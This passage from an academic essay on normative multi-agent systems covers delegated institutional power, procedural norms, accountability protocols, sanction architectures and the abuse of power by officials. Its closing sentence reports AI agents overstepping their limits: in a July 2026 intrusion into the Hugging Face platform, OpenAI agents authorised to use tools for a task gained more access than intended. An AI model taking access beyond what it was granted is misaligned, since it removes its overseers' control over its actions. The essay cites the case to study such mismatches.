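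Suppose the owner has just bought the car and hasn't been to the office. The input is x alone. The goal rule applies and outputs y, so the system has the goal that this car be an ecological vehicle. The belief rule does not apply, because there is no stamp, so y is not among the system's beliefs. The driver who got the fine was in this situation. When the clerk stamps the car, the input becomes x and z together. Strengthening the input turns "if z then y" into "if x and z then y", so the system now believes y, and its goal for this car is met. If ecological vehicles are exempt from the smog ban, chaining also gives the exemption.

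When y is missing from the output, the system doesn't believe that the car is ecological, but it doesn't yet believe that the car is *not* ecological either, and a fine may require the latter. The town can fix this with the priority ordering, by adding a default rule that a car is not an ecological vehicle and ranking the stamp rule above it. An unstamped car then triggers only the default. A stamped car triggers both rules, which conflict, and the stamp rule takes priority.

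Defenders of the classificatory reading could reply that the case only shows that someone described X badly. On this view, a *stamped* car, or perhaps a car that is both catalytic and stamped, counts as an ecological vehicle, and once we correct X we don't need goals or delegation.

That does get the status of each car right. But if the corrected rule is "stamped cars are ecological vehicles", it no longer mentions the converter, and it would be the same in a town where the clerk was supposed to stamp only her relatives' cars. If the rule is "catalytic and stamped cars are ecological vehicles", the converter is a condition on the result, but nothing connects it to what the clerk is meant to do. Under either rule, an owner whose catalytic car she turns away has no more ground for complaint than the owner of an old diesel. The goal clause distinguishes these two owners. It also provides a standard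 by which a stamp can be wrong even though it takes effect, as when the clerk stamps a car without a converter.

It is less clear that the missing piece has to be a *goal*. One could keep Jones and Sergot's arrow and add an obligation on the clerk to stamp catalytic cars, much like a legal mandate, which would have much of the same effect. The advantage of a goal is that it specifies the purpose of the stamping, which can still serve as a guide when the obligation is badly drafted or the office changes its procedure.

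A different refinement concerns the act z. When the clerk presses down on the stamp, her movement *causes* an ink mark, and the ink mark *counts as* recognition. Both relations can be written as "if ... then" rules, but only the second depends on anyone accepting it. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard separate the two relations in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*. Their logic has a construction for a physical action that causes another physical action, and it can also express that an agent plays a certain role. This would help with the impostor who copies an inspector's mark, because his hand causes the same scratch as hers and only the role differs. Boella and van der Torre's definition distinguishes the two by requiring that z be an act of agent a, but this names the inspector herself rather than her office.

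### Goals without power and power without goals

The two clauses are independent, and Boella and van der Torre name the relation that remains when either clause is missing.

If only the goal clause holds, the result is delegation of a goal. Suppose the town asks local garages to help get catalytic cars recognised as ecological vehicles. A garage can check the converter, call the owner and drive the car to the office. But even if it knows far more about converters than the clerk does, nothing it does can give a car that status, so if the clerk goes on strike, the garage has to wait.

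If only the belief clause holds, Boella and van der Torre call the result institutional empowerment. The agent's act counts as an act of the normative system, but no goal is involved. A mayor who can grant honorary citizenship is a reasonable example. When she signs the certificate, the city has honoured someone. The rules don't specify whom she should honour or require her to honour anyone, and if she leaves office without signing a certificate, no goal of the city has gone unmet.

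An agent can have a goal and a power without having delegated power, because y has to be the same in both clauses. The town might reorganise its offices and tell the clerk to handle residents' parking permits, but forget to change the rule about whose stamp creates them. She would then have the goal of issuing permits and still have the power to make cars ecological, but that power wouldn't help her issue permits. Real organisations make this sort of mistake fairly often, and the definition shows plainly what has gone wrong, which is a modest point in its favour.

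### Power to make norms

*A Model of Normative Power* (Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles, 2010) is about the power to create or modify norms, whereas the clerk's stamp changes the status of a car. In one of its examples, a professor can place a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. The model represents such a power as a tuple, an ordered list of components. One component, the "mandators", is a set of predicates that specify who holds the power. If "professor(x)" is a mandator, anyone in the role of professor can exercise the power.

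In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt object that Oren, Luck and Miles never explain what makes someone "able to exercise" a power. The only explanation is in the English gloss on the predicate, and the formal model just contains a list of people. Jones and colleagues accept simplification, since software has to run, but they want researchers to analyse the concept first, without worrying about computation, so that whoever simplifies it later knows what the simplification omits.

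The objection seems right, and it is a useful test for the other definitions. In Boella and van der Torre's logic, an agent has a power when the system has a belief rule under which the agent's act makes something true. This definition explains what a power is and can be used in calculations, although it rests on the metaphor of a system with beliefs. A programmer, however, needs a list of role-holders to check whether a request comes from a professor, and such a list attaches the power to the role directly.

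The professor in the example also has no assigned purpose. The university may hope that she will use her power to educate people, but she has the same power to impose the obligation whether she does so for the student's benefit or to lengthen her own list of publications. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos ask which obligations someone with normative power should introduce to achieve *their own* goals. That is a reasonable question for a private person drawing up a contract, but an official who chose obligations this way would be likely to commit misconduct unless her own goals happened to match the ones the institution gave her.

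### Delegation as responsibility

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) analyse delegation in terms of responsibility. They write $S_x A$ for "x is responsible for the achievement of state A" and $T_x \alpha$ for "x is responsible for the execution of action α". An agent can be responsible for an action without performing it, so $T_x\alpha$ can still be true if x orders y to do α. To say that x is responsible for doing α in person, they write $T_x\alpha^x$. The difference matters in public offices, where a head of department can usually have a clerk stamp documents but a judge must pass sentence in person.

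Delegation appears when one operator stands inside another. $S_x S_y A$ means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, and Norman and Reed adopt the axiom

$$S_x S_y A \;\rightarrow\; S_x A$$

which expresses an old legal principle, that whoever acts through another acts himself. The council that appoints the clerk is therefore responsible for the recognition she achieves, as well as for her being in charge of it.

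Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory of action rules out delegation in this sense. In their theory, an agent sees to something only if the agent's own choice guarantees it, and any combination of choices by different agents must be possible. Nobody can see to it that somebody else sees to something, because the other person could always have chosen differently. So $S_x S_y A$ is false whenever x and y are different agents. If the clerk is free to refuse, the council cannot guarantee what she does, and it seems odd to describe her stamping as something the council did. Norman and Reed can allow such delegation because their operators express responsibility, which people often have for things they could not guarantee.

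But responsibility must end somewhere, and Norman and Reed test where with an example. A psychiatric consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. The consultant is responsible for its being possible that the patient is at home. Suppose it is possible that the patient is at home if and only if it is possible that the patient is responsible for the murder. Then the consultant is responsible for its being possible that the patient is responsible for the murder. One axiom then implies that the consultant is responsible for the *possibility* of the murder, while a stronger axiom implies that the consultant may be responsible for the *murder*. Norman and Reed prefer the weaker axiom, because a court might find the consultant negligent but hardly guilty of murder.

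Most people would agree with the verdict, but the derivation depends heavily on the supposition in the middle. The next step replaces one statement with an equivalent one inside the responsibility operator, which logicians normally allow only when the equivalence is itself a theorem. The background theory therefore has to include the claim that this patient being at home means a possible murder. Norman and Reed accept that blame then depends on something outside the derivation, such as whether the consultant knew of the connection.

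They also distinguish different ways of not acting. The clerk may not stamp a car, perhaps because she never reached it in the queue. She may be responsible for not stamping it herself, which they call forbearance and write $T_x\neg\alpha^x$. Or a supervisor may be responsible for nobody's stamping it, which they call interdiction and write $T_x\neg\alpha$. The car's owner sees the same missing stamp in all three cases, but would complain about different people.

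Instructions to groups raise a similar issue. "All of you stand up!" addresses each member of a group, whereas "Someone shut the door!" needs only one of them to act. If a town tells its three clerks that catalytic cars must get a stamp, it presumably means that one of them should do it, so each clerk can assume that another will.

Norman and Reed's logic represents time, which Boella and van der Torre's definition does not, and it traces responsibility up a chain of command. But it has no counts-as relation, so the clerk and the helpful garage could both be responsible for a car's recognition, and their formulas would look the same. Its operators also require success, since $S_x A$ implies A. A clerk who never stamps the car is therefore not "responsible" for its recognition in the present tense, and describing what she has neglected requires referring to possible futures. In Boella and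 van der Torre's definition, she instead has a goal that remains unmet for as long as the car waits.

### From the definition to the office

Given the two clauses, the logic proves that a converter alone does not make a car ecological, and that having a goal does not imply having a power, nor the reverse. These results hold for any office that fits the definition.

The definition assumes the facts that determine whether a particular office fits it. The rules in $B_n$ belong to the system only because the group accepts them, and a logician who writes "if z then y" into the set assumes that acceptance without showing that it exists. The definition also assumes that the clerk can tell whether x holds. If she cannot recognise a catalytic converter, she still has the full delegated power, because both clauses concern the system's goals and beliefs and neither requires her to be able to recognise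 one.

Above all, the goal "if catalytic, then ecological" belongs to the system, which has distributed it to the official. She has her own beliefs and goals, and nothing in the definition makes her adopt this one. The car can meet every condition and the rules can be consistent while she does nothing. Boella and van der Torre therefore place her under norms as well, with other officials to notice when she breaks them.

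## Procedural norms and accountability for those who apply the rules

Suppose somebody drives an unstamped diesel into the town centre despite the smog ban. To fine the driver, an officer has to notice the car and record a violation, and someone else has to issue the fine and collect it. The town therefore needs norms that assign these jobs to particular people. Boella and van der Torre call these norms procedural, and also instrumental, because their only purpose is to help enforce the ban.

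In a 2008 tutorial, Boella, Grossi and van der Torre illustrated the same structure with taxes. The primary norm is that citizens ought to pay taxes. The check norm is that the Tax Office ought to search for evidence of evasion, and the reaction norm is that if it finds evidence against a citizen, it ought to pursue him according to the law. They call it a paradox that implementing a norm yields more norms.

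Making violations impossible, which computer scientists call regimentation, avoids this but works only for what the designer controls. The tutorial *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a bank, which can program its computers so that no account is ever overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has. The tutorial lists other substitutes for officials, such as speed cameras, retaliation by the injured party (as on eBay) and rewards for private enforcers (as in the Far West). Each of these works for some norms, but officials still have to enforce the rest.

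### Substance and procedure in law

Lawyers distinguish substantive law, which sets people's rights and duties, from procedural law, which governs how courts and officials apply it. For example, Herstein and Malcai (2024), in *The Procedure of Morality*, point out that battery has largely similar elements as a crime and as a civil wrong. But a criminal court must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court needs only a preponderance of the evidence. A person acquitted of battery for a punch can therefore still owe damages for it.

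Herstein and Malcai define procedural norms by three features. They are second-order, meaning that they concern other norms, and they deal with how someone engages with those norms, for instance by deliberating on, applying or changing them. They are also outcome neutral. The standard of proof, for example, affects who gets convicted but does not itself favour either verdict. A rule can prescribe a procedure and still be substantive. A rule that doctors must follow a certain protocol when they give patients medical information is substantive because it sets the doctors' duties, whereas a rule that courts must use expert testimony to find out what the law of negligence required of a doctor is procedural.

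The idea that some rules exist for the sake of others owes much to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished primary rules, which govern what people do, from secondary rules, which govern what the primary rules are, how they can be changed and who decides whether someone has broken one. In *On secondary rules*, Norberto Bobbio argues that what secondary rules share is being rules about rules, whereas Hart stressed that they confer powers. On his account, a rule of adjudication makes somebody a judge and gives the judge's findings a special status, but does not oblige the judge to hear cases, though he allowed that further rules might. Boella and van der Torre's procedural norms are mostly these further rules, and the power itself comes from counts-as rules.

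Their usage also differs from Herstein and Malcai's in a way that matters for officials. "Record a violation whenever an unstamped car enters the centre" is a norm about a norm, but it isn't outcome neutral, because it specifies the result the officer must reach. Herstein and Malcai would presumably classify it as substantive. "Read the number plate twice and hear the driver before you decide" is procedural on both accounts. An office normally needs both kinds of norm, and they fail in different ways, so I'll call the first kind result duties and the second process duties.

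### An obligation with officials in it

The tutorial describes an obligation by listing what the normative system and the person under the obligation want and can do. The system wants something done and counts failure to do it as a violation. It wants no violations, but is motivated to impose a sanction if one occurs. It dislikes imposing sanctions, which presumably keeps it from doing so without a reason, and the person dislikes receiving them. The system has the power to count that failure as a violation and to enforce the sanction.

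In this description the system does all the work. Boella and van der Torre's 2006 paper on delegated power also describes obligations at the level of agents, where the system's goals fall to particular officials. In simplified notation, agent a has an obligation to see to x in circumstances Y, on pain of sanction s, when

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad Y \rightarrow x \;\in\; G_n\\
&(2)\quad Y \cup \{\neg x\} \rightarrow V(\neg x, a) \;\in\; G_n^{b}\\
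&(3)\quad Y \cup \{V(\neg x, a)\} \rightarrow s \;\in\; G_n^{c}\\
&(4)\quad Y \rightarrow \neg s \;\in\; D_a
\end{aligned}
$$

$G_n$ contains the goals of the normative system n, $G_n^b$ the goals it has given to official b, and $D_a$ the desires of agent a. $V(\neg x, a)$ means that a's failure to see to x counts as a violation. In the town example, a is the driver, b is a traffic officer and c is a clerk in the fines office. Y means that the smog ban is in force and the car is not an ecological vehicle, and x means that the car stays out of the centre.

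Clause 1 states the content of the ban, which is that the town wants such cars to stay out. Clause 2 gives the officer the goal of making the car's entry count as a violation if it enters anyway. Clause 3 gives the clerk the goal of fining the driver once there is a violation. Clause 4 states that the driver would rather not pay. The officer and clerk also need the means to do their jobs. The officer has a counts-as rule under which her report makes the entry a violation, so clause 2 and this rule together amount to delegated power.

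The input to clause 3 is the violation, an institutional fact, not the car's entry into the centre. So if the officer sees the car and writes nothing, the clerk gets no goal to fine anyone. If the officer reports a car that was never there, the clerk gets that goal and may fine an innocent driver even though she does her own job correctly. This division of labour is efficient because the clerk doesn't have to watch the street, but every step after the report depends on the officer.

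Under clause 4, a driver rich enough not to mind the fine has no obligation, although most people would say that he has one and ignores it. One could fix this by asking instead whether the sanction would deter a typical driver. The clause does make sense as a rule for designers, who have little reason to threaten agents with sanctions that those agents don't mind.

The officer may not share the goal that clause 2 assigns her, and may prefer to stay indoors. The solution is to apply the definition again, with the officer in the driver's place:

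$$O_b\big(V(\neg x,a),\; s' \;\big|\; Y \cup \{\neg x\}\big)$$

In words, if the car enters the centre, the officer must count its entry as a violation or face sanction s′. Clause 2 of the driver's obligation has become clause 1 of the officer's. For the other clauses, a supervisor must have the goal of treating the officer's silence as a violation, somebody must have the goal of imposing s′ (a reprimand, say), and the officer must want to avoid it. The clerk's goal in clause 3 becomes a duty in the same way. Each duty requires work from another official, so a town has to decide where to stop adding duties.

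The officer's new duty applies only when a car has entered the centre, so it covers only failures to report. An officer who reports a car that never entered does not violate it. The town therefore needs a separate prohibition on recording violations that did not happen, with its own supervisor. That supervisor has to look for reports of cars that were not in the centre, instead of unreported cars, and will usually also have a complaint from the driver.

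### The Italian prosecutor's duty

Boella and van der Torre's legal example is the Italian public prosecutor, who must start proceedings on learning of a crime. Article 112 of the Italian Constitution requires prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings and states no exceptions. So the law contains the kind of norm that the definition predicts, a duty addressed to an official and triggered by someone else's offence.

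Other Italian laws attach conditions to this duty. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, a prosecutor who learns of a possible crime must register and investigate it, then bring charges unless there are grounds for asking a judge to close the case. Since a 2022 reform, those grounds have included evidence too weak for a reasonable expectation of conviction. The victim can oppose the request, and the judge can refuse it. For some less serious offences, the prosecutor can proceed only if the victim files a complaint.

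Practice differs further from the constitutional text. Prosecutors have far more cases than they can handle, and their offices use guidelines and priorities to decide which come first. Zanier writes in *The Legality Principle within the Italian Criminal Justice System* that compulsory prosecution is often more a myth than a real fact. The example still holds, because a duty can exist even when people often fail to perform it. But in the formal version, each violation triggers its own goal, with no limit on how many an official can pursue. A prosecutor with a thousand files and time for three hundred will leave seven hundred goals unmet whatever she does, and people want to know whether she chose the three hundred properly.

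Article 361 of the Italian Criminal Code fits the definition more closely because it combines an offence, a duty to report it to the authorities, and a sanction for failing to do so. A public official who learns of a crime through her work and fails to report it, or reports it late, faces a fine of 30 to 516 euros. The law makes an exception for offences that can be prosecuted only if the victim files a complaint.

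### Asking for an explanation

A supervisor who punishes an officer for an unrecorded violation without speaking to her will often be making a mistake. The camera may have been broken, or she may have left her post to help at an accident. In *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2023) argue that sanctions are of little use when an agent did its best and something outside its control got in the way. The organisation then needs an explanation to reach somebody who can fix the problem.

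Accountability gives someone the right to ask an agent to explain its actions. Earlier methods for specifying software let people trace who had performed an action, but Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, objected that tracing an action does not amount to one party calling another to account. A complete log of a traffic officer's movements would show that she left her post at noon, but not why, and it would not give any driver the right to find out.

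*Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (Chopra and Singh, 2021) describes accountability as a relation between an account-giver and an account-taker. The account-taker has standing to demand an explanation because she has a legitimate expectation about the account-giver's conduct. For example, a patient may expect a hospital to keep her records private, so if they leak she can demand an explanation and perhaps a remedy. A journalist who is just as curious about the leak does not have that standing.

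Chopra and Singh also separate accountability from punishment. A nurse who saves a life in an emergency by giving a drug without authorisation has broken a rule and must explain herself, but the hospital may well reward her. They therefore treat sanctions as separate requirements. A charge nurse may be accountable for marking clean beds as available, and the hospital may have a commitment to demote a charge nurse who doesn't. The organisation also hears complaints, and if it has no means of coercion, as is usual for software systems, it can cancel someone's membership or pass the complaint to a wider organisation.

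Baldoni and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the right to ask a formal structure, the accountability agreement:

$$A(x, y, r, u)$$

One agent must give another an account of a process whenever the other asks, provided that a specified condition has occurred. For example, Harold owns a bakery where staff knead the dough and set up the oven in either order, then bake the bread and sell it. Only a customer who has placed an order may ask Harold about the whole process.

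Harold may never have touched the dough, so he can answer properly only if his employees must account to him for their steps. Baldoni and colleagues therefore require the agreements to form a tree, in which each branch ends with an agent who is responsible for the step in question. Otherwise Harold would have to answer without reliable information. Similarly, when the head of a fines office has to answer to a driver for a report that a traffic officer wrote, the driver can hold the head to account only if the officer must account to the head.

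Each agreement also includes one or more account templates, which specify the form of the explanation an agent must be able to produce. For the traffic officer, a template might require the time, the plate, a photograph and the reason for any missing item. Agents in other roles must act on accounts that follow the template. If the officer reports a broken camera, the account goes to someone who repairs cameras. This is a rather mild consequence for a bad result, which fits the framework's purpose of keeping a system working when things go wrong. An officer who takes bribes also owes an account, but she has a strong incentive to write a false one that follows the template.

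Someone must also judge the account an agent gives. In *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) describe three phases in the work of a forum, or body of auditors. First, the forum gathers all the information about what the agents did and what they were permitted and obliged to do. It then puts the actions in context to decide whether they were adequate and legitimate. Finally, it passes judgment, with sanctions or rewards.

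These frameworks disagree about whether a program can be an account-giver. For Chopra and Singh, the parties are people or organisations, and one of them is accountable for whatever a program seems to do. Noriega and colleagues compare a software agent to an accountant who prepares a business owner's filing to the government. The owner answers for the filing unless the accountant broke the rules of accountancy. Baldoni and colleagues let software agents take on commitments themselves. They agree that a mere tool cannot be accountable, but think an agent with enough control over its actions can be. One could combine the two views for a program that suspends users. The program could produce the record and even the explanation, but a person or company would have to answer for a bad explanation, since it is hard to see what a penalty would mean for the program.

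### One protocol, message by message

ADOPT is a protocol (a fixed pattern of messages) that creates the evidence a forum needs. It uses commitments of the form C(x, y, p, q), in which x commits to y to bring about q if p holds. All parties can see which commitments exist and whether each one is satisfied, violated, expired or still waiting for its condition.

The town council first announces that it wants an inspector, and must list all the powers that come with the role. Anna can decline. If she applies, she commits to taking on those powers if the council accepts her. Once the council accepts her and she confirms that she has taken the role, she has a separate commitment to the council for each power. If she then commits to using a power for someone, for instance by promising to certify a trader's scale, she owes it to both the trader and the council to do so.

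So far Anna has a role but no particular task. Suppose the council now asks whether she would test every scale in the fish market by Friday. She is still free to refuse, or she can agree subject to provisions, which are things she needs but doesn't control. She asks for a set of reference weights, which commits her to taking the job if the council accepts her terms and then asks her to go ahead. The council accepts, which commits it to supplying the weights if she agrees to the final request. The council makes that request and Anna agrees. Her main commitment is now to test the scales once she has the weights. The council waits for this agreement before it buys anything, because provisions may be expensive.

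If the scales remain untested on Friday, the commitments show who has to answer for it.

| What happened | What the commitments imply |
|---|---|
| Anna declined when the council first asked | Nobody broke a commitment, and the council must find someone else |
| Anna refused after the council had accepted her terms and made its request | Anna broke her commitment to take the job |
| The council never supplied the weights | The council broke its commitment, and Anna's expired |
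| The weights arrived and Anna did not test the scales | Anna broke her main commitment |
| The weights arrived, but the job also needed something she had not asked for | Anna must answer, because by stating her terms she declared the job possible |

The ADOPT protocol addresses a defect in JaCaMo, a widely used platform for programming multi-agent systems. Baldoni and colleagues show that a JaCaMo agent can join an organisation and later receive a goal for which it has no plan. When the goal fails, they argue, one can't easily blame the agent, which never claimed to be able to achieve it, or the organisation, which can't see inside the agent. Under ADOPT, the agent states at the start whether it can achieve the goals it may be given, because only the agent knows.

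The last row of the table is harsh in some cases, as one of their examples suggests. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in her walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin, so Alice needs twice as much paint as she planned. She hadn't made light-coloured walls a condition, but hardly any painter would have. Baldoni and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to settle accountability when people rely on unstated assumptions. Their protocol lets Alice state her assumptions, but it can't ensure that she thinks of them.

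The protocol fits public office imperfectly. It holds agents accountable only for goals they have explicitly accepted. That is fair to a contractor, but a prosecutor who could decline any case would hardly have a duty to prosecute. One could say she accepted every case when she took the job, but then she could not check each one against her abilities before accepting it, which was the point of the protocol.

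ADOPT also covers only what Baldoni and colleagues call positive accountability, for doing what others expect of you. An inspector who tests every scale by Friday but fails accurate ones to help a friend has still achieved the goal as stated. Baldoni and colleagues leave negative accountability, for not harming others or getting in their way, to later work, and they omit sanctions because these vary so much between domains. They verified properties of the protocol and implemented it in JaCaMo, so it runs as designed. Finding out whether it improves officials' conduct would require comparing offices with and without it.

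### Architectures for enforcement

Research on enforcement has mostly focused on the official who imposes sanctions. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, find that most architectures for norm-following agents prevent violations, and that few deal explicitly with sanctions. They adopt a model that divides enforcement into five capabilities. A detector notices actions that the norms regulate. An evaluator decides whether an action is a violation and which sanction fits, if any. An executor applies the sanction. A controller monitors whether sanctioned agents then behave better, and a legislator uses those observations to revise the norms.

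The detector and evaluator together do the traffic officer's job, and the executor does the clerk's. The controller checks whether the fines work on drivers, whereas a supervisor would check whether the officer imposed them properly. An evaluator that fined only its rivals might still score well on the controller's measure if those rivals stopped driving.

Yan and colleagues extend an existing programming language for norms to express such arrangements, giving sanctions rules of their own. In their example, Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine of 20. A second norm then gives Bob two seconds to apply the fine, multiplied by a surcharge of 10, for a total of 200. If Bob doesn't apply it in time, the program creates a sanction that removes him from the system.

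This is very nearly Boella and van der Torre's scheme in running code, with sanctions for both the offender and the official who fails to punish the offender. It also shows how easily a designer can leave gaps. Bob's duty arises only if the program contains a figure for the surcharge, so without one, Alice's fine exists but nobody has to collect it. No norm in the example requires anyone to remove Bob. Alice escapes the fine if she has an emergency, but Bob has no such excuse and no chance to explain why he was late. The example is only an illustration of the language, and a designer could add all these things. The accountability frameworks would give Bob a chance to explain, but they give less detail on who carries out the sanction, so the two lines of work complement each other fairly well.

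Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, distinguish the duty to sanction from the authorisation to do so, whereas the Bob example combines them. By "authorisation" they mean something close to institutional power. Their example is an official, the auctioneer in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts. If nobody has accepted after a set interval, the auctioneer must announce a lower price within a few seconds. If he doesn't, the system becomes authorised to announce the price itself and to lower his public reputation, and he must pay a fine to clear the violation.

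Letting the system take over the announcement is a good design, because the bidders get their auction even though the official has failed. The system can do this because Fornara and Colombetti model it as an agent that makes no decisions and only follows rules fixed in advance. They think the designer must eventually stop adding enforcers and leave some violations unpunished. But they also think an agent of this kind can guarantee punishment for selected violations, barring software failure. Such a guarantee is plausible for a late price announcement, which a clock can detect, but would be much harder to provide for an inspector's judgment that a scale is crooked.

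A system can also share enforcement among all the agents present. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) formalises meta-norms, which require agents to sanction both those who break a norm and those who fail to sanction the breakers. If an agent drops a can on the ground, every agent who sees it has a duty to respond. Enforcement then doesn't require a special office, so no agent gains special power to abuse. But this approach relies on witnesses, so it suits littering better than tax evasion, which few people see.

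Designers also have to decide how much discretion to give enforcers. Noriega and colleagues distinguish norms whose sanctions depend on the enforcer's judgment from norms whose application leaves no discretion. According to Yan and colleagues, one earlier architecture, n-BDI, always punishes violations and rewards compliance. In Yan and colleagues' own language, a sanction can depend on circumstances such as an emergency. An enforcer without discretion cannot favour its friends, but it will also fine an ambulance driver unless the rules already include an exception for ambulances.

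### When the agents make their own procedures

In all these systems a designer writes the procedures, whereas Jeremy Pitt and colleagues study institutions whose members choose and change them while the system runs. An early example is a paper by Lloyd Kamara, Pitt and Marek Sergot on norm-governed self-organising networks, presented at the symposium that produced AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). A typical problem in the later work is sharing a common pool, such as a battery used by several households' devices. Each member contributes to the pool and requests a share, and there is rarely enough for everyone. The members appoint one member to allocate the supply and another to watch for anyone who takes more than their allocation.

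Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned several of Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting common-pool institutions into executable rules. Ostrom, a political economist, studied how villages manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that in long-lived arrangements the people affected by the rules help change them, monitors are members or are accountable to the members, sanctions start small, and disputes are cheap to settle. Ostrom's monitors answer to the people they monitor, whereas the supervisor in Boella and van der Torre's scheme acts for the normative system.

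In *Procedural Justice and 'Fitness for Purpose' of Self-Organising Electronic Institutions* (2013), Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Régis Riveret then asked how members could tell whether their procedures were any good. They look at whether the people affected can take part in decisions and see how they are made, and whether a procedure's benefit is in proportion to the resources it uses. This separates the quality of the procedure from that of the allocation. A head who hands out the battery's charge fairly, but in secret and without hearing anyone, scores badly on procedure, and the members would be in trouble if the next head were less fair.

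Participation is a limited safeguard because a majority can vote for a procedure that disadvantages everyone else, even when every member can see exactly how it works. Taking part also requires time and attention. Programs may only need to exchange a few extra messages, but people may stop attending meetings, which leaves the decisions to those who still attend.

### Cost, and obedience to the letter

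These procedures make enforcement more work. A superior can give an order in one message, but a successful task in ADOPT takes seven, from the first call to the final report. Programs can exchange seven messages with almost no overhead, but if a person has to fill in a form for each one, the inspector may spend more of the week filling in forms than checking scales.

Joanna Abraham and Madhu Reddy studied how patients moved from the emergency department to a neurosciences ward in a 501-bed academic hospital, and found that staff sometimes broke reporting rules to avoid extra work. Chopra and Singh use these findings as a test case. Departments had to report free beds to a central office, which alone could assign them. Nurses near the end of a shift sometimes did not report a free bed, because a new patient would have meant about an hour of cumbersome work. Staff also hid beds so that the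 central office could not mark them as dirty, which would have required immediate cleaning. After conflicts over assignments, charge nurses refused transfers and delayed discharges to avoid new admissions. Patients sometimes waited hours longer than necessary.

Chopra and Singh propose clearer lines of accountability. For example, the neurosciences department would commit to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it came free, and employees would gain the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee compliance and only gives the hospital grounds for holding the department to account. They did not try the proposal in the hospital. The power to decline work is probably its best part, since it addresses the reason nurses hid beds. Without that power, tired staff would have the same reason to evade the new reporting duty.

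Officials can also obey a procedure while defeating its purpose. This is always possible because procedural norms are means to an end. A prosecutor can open a file on every reported crime, as the law requires, and leave the inconvenient ones untouched until the time limit for prosecution runs out. An inspector can fill in every line of the account template for a test that took three seconds.

Duties that are easy for a supervisor to verify tend to be easy for an official to satisfy without doing the job. "Patrol the centre for three hours a day" is a process duty that is easy to check, but an officer can satisfy it while sitting in a café. A result duty, such as "Record a violation if and only if one occurred", is very hard to obey to the letter while defeating its purpose. However, to check whether the officer obeyed it, a supervisor has to know which cars entered the centre, and the town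 appointed the officer because it didn't know that. An office that wants to reduce both problems has to put resources into getting independent information, for example through random inspections or complaints from the people affected.

Accountability helps here because reviewers can ask questions that nobody wrote down in advance. A judge who reviews a request to close a case can ask why the prosecutor never interviewed the obvious witness, even if no rule required that interview. This works only if the person asking understands the job and has time to read the answer. A forum with a thousand accounts to review, like the prosecutor with a thousand files, will probably start checking only whether the forms are complete.

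## Abuse of power in logical models

The clerk who stamps cars as ecological vehicles can complete every form correctly and still approve a car she should not. The rule $z \rightarrow y$ makes any stamped car an ecological vehicle, whether or not it has a catalytic converter. If she stamps an old diesel, its owner can therefore drive it into the town centre despite the smog ban.

The stamped diesel still counts as ecological even if it turns out to have no catalytic converter, because strengthening the input turns "if stamped, then ecological" into "if stamped and not catalytic, then ecological". To remove that status, the town needs another rule that ranks above the one about stamps, for instance that a supervisor's revocation makes a car non-ecological.

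The clerk's delegated goal, "if catalytic, then ecological", applies only to cars with converters, so stamping a diesel doesn't violate it. To rule that out, the town has to give her a second goal, "if not catalytic, then not ecological", much as it needed a separate prohibition to stop the traffic officer from reporting cars that were never in the centre.

Suppose it does so. We can then feed the same facts into the system's beliefs and into the clerk's goals, and compare what comes out. If $\mathit{out}(R, A)$ is what the rules R yield from the facts A, a stamped diesel gives

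$$y \in \mathit{out}(B_n, \{\neg x, z\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg y \in \mathit{out}(G_n^a, \{\neg x, z\})$$

The system regards a non-catalytic car with a stamp as ecological, although its goal is that the car not be ecological. The mismatch is reversed for a catalytic car without a stamp. A supervisor could find both errors by comparing the register with the cars, but the comparison would not show whether the clerk was lazy, corrupt or mistaken.

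### Four forms of abuse

An agent can use a valid power when the conditions for using it are not met. In *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010), for example, several agents share a resource, and a chair has the power to assign the "floor" to one of them for a set time. The chair does not always have permission to use this power, so an assignment can take effect and still break the rules.

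Officials can also abuse a power by failing to use it. In the same protocol, the chair must assign the floor whenever it is permitted to, so a chair that does nothing is also at fault. The clerk might leave a catalytic car waiting because she is lazy, or because a dealer has bribed her to hold up a rival's cars. These cases look the same in the logic, which has no payoffs to represent the attraction of a bribe.

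Someone may also act with the ability but without the power. Suppose the town suspends the clerk, but she takes the stamp home and keeps using it. Like the impostor who copied the inspector's mark, she exploits other people's belief in a power she does not have, so strictly speaking she is not abusing a power. It still makes sense to count this as a form of abuse, because the public suffers in much the same way and the town has to guard against it.

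Finally, an official can use a power correctly in form but for a wrong purpose. Suppose the clerk may recall any stamped car for a new inspection, which takes the owner a morning. After a newspaper editor criticises her, she recalls the editor's car five times in a year. Each recall is valid and permitted, and the conditions in the rules all hold, so comparing beliefs with goals does not reveal the abuse.

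### Governed nets

The suspended clerk shows that an official can keep her ability to act after losing her institutional power. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Andrea Marino, Giovanni Sileno and two colleagues propose a way to search a design for such mismatches before anyone uses it. They cite the July 2026 intrusion into the Hugging Face platform, in which OpenAI agents authorized to use tools for a task gained more access than the designers intended.

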